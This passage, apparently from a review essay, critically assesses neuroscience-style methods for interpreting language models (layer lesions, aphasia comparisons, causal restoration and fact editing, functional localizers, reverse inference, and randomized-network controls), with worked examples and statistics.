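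Both cases still support a weaker conclusion, that the two layers don't make the same contribution in different amounts. If B's update had been a multiple of A's, both tasks would have done at least as well under whichever deletion kept the larger update, and no crossover could have occurred. To tell the two models apart, the experimenter has to compare numerical results, not just passes and failures.

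### Lesions in a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried lesions on a system engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two.

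Some transistors were necessary for just one game, so the chip showed double dissociations between games. But transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none of them is dedicated to a game. A researcher could have wrongly concluded from the lesions that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed without showing what those transistors did.

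The choice of tasks partly explains the failure. Each game uses many operations, and the three games were not chosen to differ in a particular one. Comparing programs that add numbers with programs that only move them might have revealed the adding circuits. A transistor is also a far smaller part of a chip than a layer is of a language model. The study is therefore a better argument against inferring functions from broad tasks than against lesions in general. The same problem arises when researchers delete a layer and compare scores on school mathematics and common sense, since both benchmarks require many operations.

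### The case for borrowing the method

He et al. argue that neuroscientists have spent decades studying systems too complex to understand from the activity of individual neurons, and have learned which mistakes to avoid. They organise the borrowed methods by three levels that the vision scientist David Marr proposed. The computational level describes what a system achieves, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a cash register adds prices (computational), might do so digit by digit with decimal numbers (algorithmic), and could be built from either gears or silicon (implementation).

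Removing components is an implementation-level method. Claim 3, that a layer performs a step of a task, also depends on the algorithmic level, because it can be true only if the task has such a step. He et al. hold that each level constrains the others and that researchers should state which one they are studying. This is a sensible defence of removing components, but only as one of several methods.

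*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* argues that researchers have no independent standard for judging what a model's components do, and that brain damage could supply one. The study used LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures and whose language part has 40 layers. The researchers disturbed one layer at a time by multiplying some of its weights by random numbers, then classified the model's errors in naming pictures and completing sentences.

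They then trained a regression on stroke patients (214 for naming and 184 for sentences) to predict damage in 24 brain regions from a patient's mixture of errors. Feeding the model's errors into this regression gave an imaginary brain lesion. They compared it with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and with lesions of five patients picked at random. The similar patients matched better in 67.1% of naming conditions and 68.3% of sentence conditions (chance would be 50%). The average gain in correlation was just 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

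This comparison provides almost no evidence about the language model. The regression and the average over the five most similar patients both estimate the typical lesion of patients who make certain errors, so they should agree better than chance for any plausible mixture of errors, including an invented one. The comparison doesn't take into account which layer the researchers disturbed. The result therefore mainly confirms that the regression works for patients.

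Meaning-related errors in the model also pointed to different brain pathways from sound-related errors, but the researchers acknowledge that this split may have come from the patients through the regression. They also note that similar errors can have different causes. A patient who gives no answer may be trying to do the task but unable to retrieve a word, whereas a badly disturbed model may fail to start generating text. Two of the researchers own stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

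### Artificial aphasias

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* directly compares damaged models with patients who have aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage. The study covers five models of about 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. The researchers damaged four matrices in the attention sublayer and three in the feed-forward sublayer.

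The damaged models answered 20 prompts that asked them to describe a scene, understand words and sentences, or repeat a phrase. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each of the 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms. It also scored 5,000 samples from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it, all taken from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech.

Damage to attention and feed-forward sublayers had slightly different effects. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention damage and 59.4% after feed-forward damage. Feed-forward damage made answers vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to drift off topic. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of rates for all 21 symptoms was 3.7 percentage points, about the same as between adjacent severity levels.

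The difference held up when the researchers compared lesions that changed the model's next-token probabilities by similar amounts, so severity alone probably doesn't explain it. But it is a difference between averages. Given one lesion's symptoms, a classifier correctly identified whether the damage was to attention or to a feed-forward sublayer about 55% of the time in a model it wasn't trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

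Which symptoms go with which sublayer is even less certain. Rescoring some of the answers with a second language model gave a difference of about the same size, but largely different symptoms accounted for it.

Symptoms also varied with the depth of the damage. Omitted words and simplified sentences were most common after damage to the very first layers, and several problems of meaning also peaked in the first half. False starts and sound-like errors peaked at about 60% of the depth, and damage beyond about 70% caused almost no symptoms. The late layers may still matter, since Csordás and colleagues found that skipping late layers of Llama 3.1 70B changed its output probabilities about as much as skipping early ones. A list of conspicuous symptoms can miss such changes, because a word may become much less probable and still be the model's first choice.

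The mixture of symptoms was unlike that of the human speakers:

| Symptom | AphasiaBank speakers | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also occurred together less often in the models. In a smaller set of texts that speech therapists had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only 3 did in models. Of 306 human samples, 50 fitted the textbook description of an aphasia syndrome, compared with none of the 255 from models.

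Much of the repetition would have occurred without damage. When the task was to produce connected text, the average rate of loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers was 32.3% in intact models and 33.4% in damaged ones. The models always chose the most probable next token, which makes small models more likely to repeat themselves. In one check, random sampling with a penalty on repetition eliminated the loops after damage to a feed-forward matrix. The human comparison therefore shows that damaged models don't write like patients, but not that damage causes the difference.

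At 7 billion parameters, by contrast, destroying a matrix in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct caused no detectable symptoms. Removing 25% of the weights from one kind of feed-forward matrix in several layers at once caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for a kind of attention matrix. At least some of these matrices therefore matter for fluent text, even though damaging a single layer didn't reveal it. The multi-layer result came from a small follow-up, however, and doesn't show whether the layers can compensate for damage to one another or each make a small contribution.

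### Studies that report human-like aphasia

Four other studies from 2026 report closer resemblances. They differ mainly in how they chose the damage and what they counted as a match.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied language models using two types of aphasia: Broca's, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. They trained copies of each model on transcripts from both kinds of patient and noted which units contributed most to the learning. They then damaged up to 2% of the units in the original models, starting with those that had contributed most. This lowered scores on a clinical test more than damaging the same number of random units did.

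The controls matched the number of units but not their importance. Units that contribute strongly to learning any text will probably do more damage than random ones, whether or not they relate to aphasia. The evidence for two separate types is also weak. In OLMo, an ordinary transformer, Broca and Wernicke lesions lowered the overall score along nearly the same curve. The curves diverged in OLMoE, whose feed-forward sublayers consist of 64 separate networks called experts, with 8 active for each token. But Wernicke lesions only lowered the overall score faster, which is a difference in severity, while a double dissociation would need two scores that moved in opposite directions.

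*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched more deliberately for attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble a given type of aphasia. It asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and used a classifier trained on AphasiaBank to rate how much each answer resembled that type. The search ranked the heads by how much removing each one raised the rating, removed them in order until the classifier rated the type more likely than not, and then restored as many as it could without losing the effect. It succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. Experts checked answers from seven of the models after heads were removed, and agreed with the classifier on 90% of those answers.

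Broca and Wernicke lesions in the same model shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, about three times the number expected by chance. More importantly, the lesions damaged language generally but produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. A patient who shows Broca's aphasia when telling the story of Cinderella shows it in other speech too. The search seems to have found heads whose removal led the classifier to label one answer as the intended type, which is a much weaker result than finding the parts responsible for grammar.

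In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to match the naming patterns of 278 individual patients. They again used LLaVA 1.6, added noise to one layer at a time, and sorted the model's answers into seven categories. For 97.8% of patients, at least one setting reproduced the patient's rates in six or more categories, within the variation expected when a patient repeats the test.

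But the matches were drawn from 4,000 settings, with 50 random versions of each. In a fairer test, each patient could be matched only to one of five settings drawn at random, and 34.9% of patients had a match. The figure was 25.8% for artificial profiles that kept each category's frequencies but scrambled the combinations. The model's errors therefore combine somewhat as patients' errors do.

The match depended partly on which units the random noise hit. When the researchers took the median over the 50 versions of a setting instead of the best one, the share of patients with a good match fell from 97.8% to 55.8%. But restricting the damage to the units that were most active during naming changed the share of good matches by only about 1 percentage point. The researchers conclude that similar outputs don't imply similar mechanisms. Even the position of the damage is uncertain, because semantic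 errors were most common after damage to layers 17 to 29 in this study, but after damage to layers 8 to 20 of the same model in the stroke-lesion study.

A model and a patient can make errors at the same rate but on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, compared the two picture by picture for 88 patients. They also reversed the usual inference from errors to function by predicting errors from how the model works. They reasoned that because a language model chooses among words by meaning but has no stage that assembles speech sounds, its errors should match patients' errors of meaning but not their errors of sound. The model's errors correlated with the patients' in six of eight categories (0.32 to 0.50), but not in the other two, which depend on sound (0.11 and 0.08).

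The advantage of this design is that it makes a prediction that could have failed and doesn't require clean removal. But the prediction was less precise than the paper suggests. The researchers had called two of the six matching categories ambiguous, and one of those, nonwords that resemble the target, also involves sound. Yang, Guan and colleagues had found that the same model readily produces such nonwords, and took this as evidence that it does have some knowledge of sound structure. Pictures may also be hard for both patients and models for reasons unrelated to shared stages, for example because they show unfamiliar objects. In any case, the result concerns stages of human word production and doesn't assign a function to any layer.

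### Restoring a state and editing a fact

Restoration, used in the Space Needle example earlier, reverses the lesion method by putting an internal state from a clean run back into a damaged one. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) found that restoring feed-forward outputs in a range of middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, was especially effective at recovering the correct answer. They took this as evidence that those sublayers store facts, and showed that changing one sublayer's weights could replace a fact with a new one.

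If restoration finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layer where restoration has the largest effect. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), mainly on GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. For each fact, they compared the effect of restoration at each layer with the success of editing there, and found the two essentially unrelated. Edits often worked well far from where restoration located the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success much better than the restoration results did. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In one variant, which made the model give the original answer despite a corrupted prompt, restoration helped to predict success, but still far less than the choice of layer did.

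The residual stream makes this less surprising. Suppose an edit has to add a vector d to the stream to change "Paris" to "Rome". If the layers in between left d alone, adding it to the update of layer 5 or of layer 15 would give the same final state. The edit can be made at a different layer from the one that wrote "Paris", as long as it comes before the layers that use the information. So a successful edit at a layer isn't evidence that the layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues' result doesn't prove that restoration found the wrong place either, since finding information and overriding it are different tasks.

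Restoration can also appear to work for trivial reasons. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, restoring a single head usually ended the aphasia-like answer. This was largely guaranteed, because the search had already restored every head it could without losing the effect. More importantly, the classifier judged 80% of the resulting answers to be machine-like nonsense and only 13% to be normal speech.

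The study also included an attempt to undo the lesions by removing the direction in the stream that distinguished patients' speech from normal speech. This ended the target behaviour in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of those answers were nonsense. Removing a random direction ended the behaviour in 50 or 51 cases. A restoration test therefore needs to show that normal performance returns, and that unrelated changes don't restore it equally well.

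### Repairing the lesion method

Joint deletions are the most direct way to deal with backups. Let D(A) be the damage from deleting A, and D(A, B) the damage from deleting both. Their interaction is

D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

A positive value means deleting both does more damage than the two single deletions added together, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A negative value means the damage overlaps, as with the neighbouring layers in *Accordion*. An 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs of layers and 82,160 groups of three, so researchers usually need a hypothesis about which layers back each other up to choose which combinations to test.

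Random damage is a useful control only if it is comparable to the targeted damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, destroying one kind of attention matrix throughout the first 13 layers of Gemma cut the average answer from 27.4 words to 2.9, while removing the same number of weights at random left it at 27.3. This shows that the location of the damage matters. But destroying whole matrices would affect the model differently from removing scattered weights even if no matrix had a special function. A better control would destroy other whole matrices and raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount as the targeted damage. If the targeted damage still did more harm to a particular ability, such as arithmetic, general severity couldn't explain the difference.

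The same study also set the weights to their average instead of zero, in case zero was an unnatural value, and got similar results. But the average was so close to zero that the two changes were nearly identical. Replacing a layer's output with its average output, F̄, would be a more direct test.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of controls. The researchers identified weights that mattered in English, Chinese and French, and removed the top 1% from every layer so that no layer could easily take over from another. The models' ability to predict the brain activity of people listening to a story in one of those languages fell by 60.32%, while removing weights at random did much less harm.

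However, the damage was extreme. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Assigning every token the same probability would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, about 150,000 for Qwen, so the damaged model did much worse than uniform guessing. Its poor match with the brain could therefore reflect general collapse.

The language-specific lesions are more informative. Removing weights that mattered mostly for one language selectively weakened predictions for native speakers of that language, but the model still worked overall. General collapse can't easily explain a pattern that changes with the language. This double dissociation supports the view that the two sets of weights have different functions, but it doesn't locate either function in a layer, because the weights were spread through all the layers.

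Measuring downstream change helps to separate what a layer does from how the rest of the model responds. An experimenter can compare layer A's total effect with its direct effect, measured with the later layers' updates held at their original values, as McGrath and colleagues did for sublayers. If holding those updates fixed removes most of the damage, A mattered mainly through its effect on later layers. A may have supplied those layers with information for the task, or only kept their inputs in a familiar format. Replacing A's update with its average, or with the update from a carefully matched prompt, can help to distinguish these two possibilities.

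### How far each standard holds

The simple form of lesion necessity fails for layers, but it can be repaired. If deleting a layer harms a task much more than equally severe damage elsewhere, that is good evidence that the trained model uses the layer for the task. The evidence is stronger if replacing the layer's output with its average does similar harm. It is also stronger for the later layers of models such as Llama 3.1 70B, where deleting a layer has little effect on what the following layers do. It is weaker evidence that another model, or the same one after retraining, would need that layer. A deletion that causes no harm supports very little until joint deletions have ruled out backups. No deletion result alone can justify claim 3.

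Double dissociation holds up better if researchers draw a weaker conclusion from it. If deleting one layer impairs one task more and deleting another layer impairs a second task more, and this repeats over varied prompts, that is strong evidence that the two layers don't do the same job to different degrees. It isn't evidence that each task has its own layer, because two layers with overlapping contributions can produce a perfect double dissociation. To show separate functions, researchers would need to measure directly what each layer adds and which later layers use it. With those measurements, the double dissociation is useful mainly as a check that the differences affect behaviour.

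## Inferring function from activity

In a subtraction study, people in a scanner might look at pictures in one condition and name them in another. Researchers subtract the activity in the first condition from the activity in the second and attribute the difference to naming. This inference is safe only if naming leaves the other mental processes unchanged, an assumption called pure insertion.

*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* describes a case in which the assumption fails. Part of the inferior temporal cortex responds when people recognise an object. Retrieving the sound of a word doesn't activate this region by itself, but it greatly changes the region's response to objects. These invented activity levels follow the same pattern:

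| | No word retrieved | Word retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No object | 1 | 1 |
| Object | 3 | 6 |

Subtraction uses only the bottom row, where 6 − 3 = 3. An experimenter using it would attribute those 3 units to retrieving the word, although retrieval adds nothing in the top row. The extra activity is an interaction, (6 − 3) − (1 − 1) = 3, and detecting it requires a factorial design, which measures all four conditions.

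Friston's *Imaging neuroscience* (1998) gives an example from reading. One might wrongly label a visual area a word-form area because it responds more to words than to strings of invented letters. The area could respond equally to any string of letters until higher areas, which retrieve the sounds of words, boost its response to words. Silencing those higher areas might then abolish this preference.

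Pure insertion, the assumption that a process can be added without changing the others, fails in a transformer too. A layer that adds F to the residual stream also changes a later layer's update, G, by roughly G′F. But an experimenter can measure this interaction by adding F by hand to a run and leaving everything else the same. Only F differs at the point of insertion, so any change in the later updates is due to the interaction.

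A functional localizer uses subtraction only to choose units, which the researcher then tests in new conditions. An interaction in the original contrast matters less because the conclusion about function depends mainly on the results from the new conditions.

### Reverse inference

Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to calculate how strongly activity in a region supports the presence of a mental process:

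P(process | active) = P(active | process) P(process) / [P(active | process) P(process) + P(active | no process) P(no process)]

P(process) is how likely the process was, given the task, before anyone looked at the brain. One test of the inference from activity in Broca's area to language used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8%). The ratio of the two rates, called the Bayes factor, is 2.3, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. If P(process) for language was 50%, activity in the area raises the probability of language to 69%.

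Those figures are for a cube of tissue 20 mm wide. With a 4 mm cube the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and with a 40 mm cube it fell to 1.7, so smaller regions were more selective.

Here is an invented example for a language model. Some direction in the residual stream is active in 80% of prompts that need arithmetic and in 20% of other prompts, and 10% of all prompts need arithmetic. If the direction is active, the probability of arithmetic is

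0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

The Bayes factor is 4, but arithmetic is still the less likely explanation because it was rare to start with.

In one respect, reverse inference works better for models than for brains. Poldrack had to estimate a brain region's selectivity from published studies, which a database sorted into coarse categories such as "language" and "memory". A researcher studying a model can choose thousands of prompts to measure how often a component is active when the model is carrying out a given process and how often it is active otherwise.

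However, the residual stream makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the direction is active after layer 10 and again after layer 11. Treating these as independent readings gives a Bayes factor of 16 and a probability of 64%. If layer 11 only passed on what was already in the stream, the second reading adds no evidence and the probability is still 31%. Either reading can be evidence that the model is doing arithmetic, but not that layer 11 is doing it.

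### A signal written once

A hypothetical model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and receives two kinds of prompt, A and B. Layer 5 adds 3 units to the residual stream along one direction for A prompts and none for B prompts. No other layer changes the stream along that direction.

| Layer | Difference in the layer's update | Difference in the state after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
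| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 31 | 0 | 3 |

A researcher who looked for layers whose states distinguish A from B would find 27, but only layer 5 produced the difference.

This follows from the residual equation. Write D for the average in condition A minus the average in condition B. Since the state is a sum,

D(h_(l+1)) = D(h_0) + D(F_0) + D(F_1) + … + D(F_l)

Because transformer layers add to a shared representation, the difference between two hidden states at a given layer is the sum of the differences contributed by the embeddings and by every layer so far. This violates the assumption that activity in a part reflects work done in that part.

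A later visual area in the cortex may also distinguish two pictures only because V1 does. But neurons in the later area have to fire to carry the distinction, and they usually recode it. A transformer layer can add nothing to the shared representation, and any distinction already there will still be present, unchanged, in the layer's output.

### Growth, erasure and reaction

In real models, a signal rarely stays constant after a layer writes it. The next table extends the example, again with invented numbers. The last column divides the difference in the state by the length of the stream, because each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream.

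| Layer | What it does only in condition A | Difference in update | Difference in state | Length of stream | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Writes the signal | 3 | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| 6 | Removes a fifth of it | −0.6 | 2.4 | 11 | 22% |
| 12 | Removes most of the rest | −2 | 0.4 | 16 | 2.5% |
| 20 | Reads what is left and writes in another direction | 0 | 0.4 | 20 | 2% |

As the shared representation grows, a signal from an early layer becomes a smaller part of what later layers read, even if no layer removes it. A model could compensate by giving its later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues note that most models are trained with weight decay, which discourages this.

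Growth also makes a signal statistically weaker, though often not weak enough to disappear. In the simpler example, where no layer erases anything, every layer might also add independent random variation along the direction, with a standard deviation of 1. With 240 prompts in each condition, the t-value (the difference divided by its standard error) would then be about 13 after layer 5 and about 6 after layer 31, both far beyond chance. The t-value peaks at the right layer here only because no later layer strengthens the signal.

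Layer 12 has a large negative update contrast. A search for only positive differences would miss it, and a search by absolute size would list it alongside layer 5, even though layer 12 undoes what layer 5 did.

Layer 20 is harder to classify. Its update differs between the conditions in a new direction, so it does something specific to condition A, but only in response to layer 5. Even a contrast between updates doesn't distinguish the origin of a signal from a reaction to it. It also doesn't show whether a layer computed the signal or its attention sublayer copied it from another token's stream, where an earlier layer had written it.

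Normalization can even create a difference in a component to which no layer wrote one. Suppose the stream is (4, 3, 0) in condition B and (4, 3, 12) in condition A. The second number is 3 in both, but the streams have lengths of 5 and 13, so after rescaling to length 1 the second number is 0.60 in B and 0.23 in A. A researcher comparing the normalized states would label that component selective for B.

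### Contrasting updates, then intervening

These problems suggest a repair in three steps.

1. Contrast the updates instead of the states. This needs no new recordings, because layer l's update is h_(l+1) − h_l. Contrasting the attention and feed-forward outputs separately helps to identify signals that attention may have copied from other tokens.
2. Separate sources from reactions. Remove the difference from a layer's input, run that layer again and see whether its update still differs. In the example, layer 20's extra output would disappear, while layer 5's would remain.
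3. Intervene on the signal. Add layer 5's 3 units during a run on a B prompt and check whether the model behaves more as it does on A prompts. Then remove them during a run on an A prompt. Vectors of the same length in random directions serve as a control.

The third step is necessary because a layer can write a signal that nothing later uses. This step tests the effect of that signal alone, whereas deleting the whole layer would also remove everything else the layer writes.

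The update contrast works only if prompts A and B are closely matched. If they differ in most of their words, their embeddings differ too, and nearly every layer's update will differ between the two conditions, so the contrast won't locate anything. Prompts that differ in one word, or in the order of two names, narrow the possibilities.

### A language localizer for language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, took a localizer that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas and applied it to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence", and recorded the output of every transformer block at the last token. Each number in these outputs counts as a unit, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per block, has 131,072 units.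 They ranked the units by how reliably each was more active for sentences than for non-words and called the top ones the model's language network.

They then disabled these units in ten of the models and measured performance on three sets of language tests. Disabling the top 0.125%, or about 164 units in the Llama model, lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With the top 1% disabled, the Llama model continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of", whereas with a random 1% disabled it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

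The selected units also behaved as expected on new material, responding most to sentences and less to equations, computer code or random characters. They predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, but only when the researchers used a small number of units. With 0.5% or 1% of the model's units, the selected and random units did not differ reliably in either of two brain datasets.

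Other localizers worked less consistently. One contrasted hard sums with easy ones to find units for demanding reasoning. Another contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Removing the reasoning units had the expected selective effect in three of ten models, and removing the theory of mind units did so in four of ten.

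This is strong evidence that the language units matter far more to these models than random units do, but weaker evidence that the models have a separate language system. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the damaged models, unlike patients with damaged language areas, can't attempt any task, because every task reaches them in words. The results could therefore also mean that the localizer found units that everything depends on.

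The number of language units in a layer is weak evidence of whether that layer processes language. The units are taken from block outputs, so the contrast compares states of the shared representation, which include what earlier layers wrote. A layer with many language units may only be passing that information along.

### A stricter contrast

Any single contrast can pick up an irrelevant difference between its two sets of stimuli. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tried to avoid this with a conjunction, which requires a unit to pass several contrasts. One set of stories had two conditions that call for theory of mind (false beliefs and desires) and control conditions that don't, including outdated photographs and descriptions of people. The researchers compared every theory-of-mind condition with every control condition and scored each unit by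 its smallest t-value. A unit with t-values of 6, 5, 4 and 1 would score 1 and fail, despite its high average.

They built four such sets of stories, about 1,400 items in total, and tested 20 models. In each model they set the selected units, never more than 1% of the total, to zero. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of the least selective units.

Averaged over models and localizers, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tests by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, only 0.06 more than removing the control units did. About three quarters of the drop therefore came from zeroing units of any kind. The extra 0.06 was reliable, but it appeared in only two of the four story sets when the researchers analysed them separately. Results were similar for pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words.

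Choosing units by the stricter conjunction method instead of an ordinary contrast made no detectable difference to the damage caused by disabling them. About half to two thirds of the units were the same under both methods. The conjunction's units were less stable, responding selectively to new stories in 5 to 7 of 10 tests, against 8 or more for the ordinary contrasts.

Damage to some of the theory-of-mind units also impaired entity tracking, the ability to remember where objects are and what has happened to them. False-belief stories require this ability too, so the units may serve a more general skill, as Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge.

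Requiring units to pass every contrast guards against confounded stimuli but not against inherited signals, because these units were also coordinates of the state after each block. In the written-once example, units in every layer from 5 to 31 could pass all the contrasts. Tsvilodub and colleagues found units mostly in the middle and late layers for one set of stories, and in the last layers for another. Signals that accumulate in the stream would produce much the same pattern no matter which layers wrote them.

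### What a localized unit is

A voxel in a brain scan has its own cells and connections, whereas a unit in these two studies is one number in the residual stream, read at one depth. The numbers in position 500 after layer 10 and after layer 11 count as two units, although the second is the first plus whatever layer 11 added. The Llama model's 131,072 units are therefore 4,096 running totals, each read 32 times.

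Setting a unit to zero after layer 10 is a lesion to many layers' work at once, because it deletes everything that the embedding and all layers up to 10 have written to that unit. Later layers may write to it again.

The shared representation also makes the number of units a poor measure of lesion size. One per cent of 131,072 units (4,096 positions at each of 32 depths) is about 1,311. A random lesion of that size would cover roughly 1,130 positions, mostly at one depth each. A localizer that found the same positions at every depth could select all of its units from just 41 positions. The random lesion would then affect many more positions and still do far less harm, which counts in favour of the language units being special.

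Units that distinguish sentences from non-words may be special for reasons unrelated to language. Some positions in the residual stream hold much larger values than others. Zeroing one of them shortens the whole vector, so normalization enlarges all the other values the next layer receives. A fairer control would remove units at the same depths that have equally large typical values but don't distinguish sentences from non-words.

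The positions are also partly arbitrary, because rotating the stream and its matrices together leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If the difference between two conditions is (3, 0), a localizer finds one selective unit. After a 45-degree rotation, the same difference is about (2.1, 2.1), and the localizer finds two less selective units. The number of selective units therefore depends on the axes, while the direction and length of the difference are properties of the model. Training does seem to favour some axes, as the unusually large values suggest, so the positions have some meaning, but localizing a direction is safer than localizing a list of positions.

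### Pooling by position

Brain researchers often combine data from many people by stretching each brain to fit a common template and averaging the activity at each point. This works to the extent that the same point has the same function in everyone. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (2022) explains that the method loses information outside the sensory areas because functional regions there vary in location from person to person. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (2026) adds that the problem is worst where regions with different functions are neighbours, as in the frontal and temporal language areas. *Performing group-level functional image analyses based on homologous functional regions* (2019) notes that some people even rely mainly on the right hemisphere for language and others on the left.

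Using named anatomical areas instead of points doesn't solve this. *The Extended Language Network* (2026) finds that the borders in standard atlases often cut through a functional region, or place it in different areas in different people. It recommends defining regions by function within each individual, whichever atlas a researcher uses.

Separately trained models have even less in common. Human brains develop along a shared plan, so V1 is at the back of nearly everyone's head. Two transformers with identical designs start from different random weights, and unit 500 in one has no particular relation to unit 500 in the other, so averaging same-numbered units across such models would be meaningless. Fine-tuned copies of one model are an exception, because they start from the same weights. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that language units were distributed similarly across layers before and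 after models were trained to follow instructions.

Relative depth can replace some of the missing anatomy. Linear maps between two Qwen models worked best between layers at the same fraction of total depth, so comparing the middle of one model with the middle of another is reasonable. But relative depth gives only one coordinate, while a brain template gives three, and it doesn't show which directions in one model's stream match those in another's. To match directions, a researcher has to run the same localizer in each model or fit a map between their states.

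Averaging across models at the same relative depth can also create apparent stages that no model has. If a signal appears abruptly at 40% of the depth in one model and at 60% in another, the average curve rises halfway at 40%, stays level, and rises the rest of the way at 60%. This looks like a two-step process. Plotting each model separately avoids the mistake.

The main lesson from the localizer literature is to define functional parts within each individual before comparing individuals. This lesson therefore applies well to models, and it matters more for them than for brains.

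### Checks that don't depend on regions

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity appeared to track the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The remedies are statistical and don't assume that a system has regions.

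The salmon's apparent responses came from testing thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests. With 131,072 units and a 5% threshold, about 6,550 would look selective by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000004. This is stricter than necessary because the units overlap from layer to layer, but it still limits false positives. A localizer that takes the top 1% always returns 1,311 units, even if none are selective, so it also needs a test of whether their selectivity exceeds chance.

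Held-out tests guard against a related error, mistaking noise for selectivity. If none of the units is selective and their t-values are pure noise, the top 1% will still average about 2.7 on the data used to choose them, but about zero on new data. Both localizer studies passed some version of this test. AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded responses to new sentences and non-words, and Tsvilodub and colleagues held out each tenth of their stories in turn.

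Neither check would catch everything that a random network can produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes, which are simple decoders, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the states of BERT with random weights. The probes did better than guessing even on reviews they hadn't seen. Random weights still give each word its own vector, so a probe can presumably learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. The states do contain the information the probe uses, even though the network hasn't been trained.

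The paper therefore compares the trained network with many randomized ones. If B is the number of randomized networks and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

For example, if 2 of 100 randomized networks match the trained one, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. With BERT, probes for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't reliably better than probes on 100 randomized copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, were reliably better than those on the randomized copies only at the middle layers.

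One version of this control, which suits the residual stream particularly well, keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes only the layers. The same paper tried this with Pythia-160m, using the model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and after passing through all the random layers they still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was far larger than chance would explain. But a researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would have attributed geographic information to the layers that was mostly in the embeddings.

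What a randomized control tests depends on what is randomized, so the paper recommends that researchers report which kind they used. Randomizing one block tests what that block's training adds, while shuffling the labels tests whether the decoder would find a pattern even in arbitrary labels. The paper also calls such controls a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all outperform a random network.

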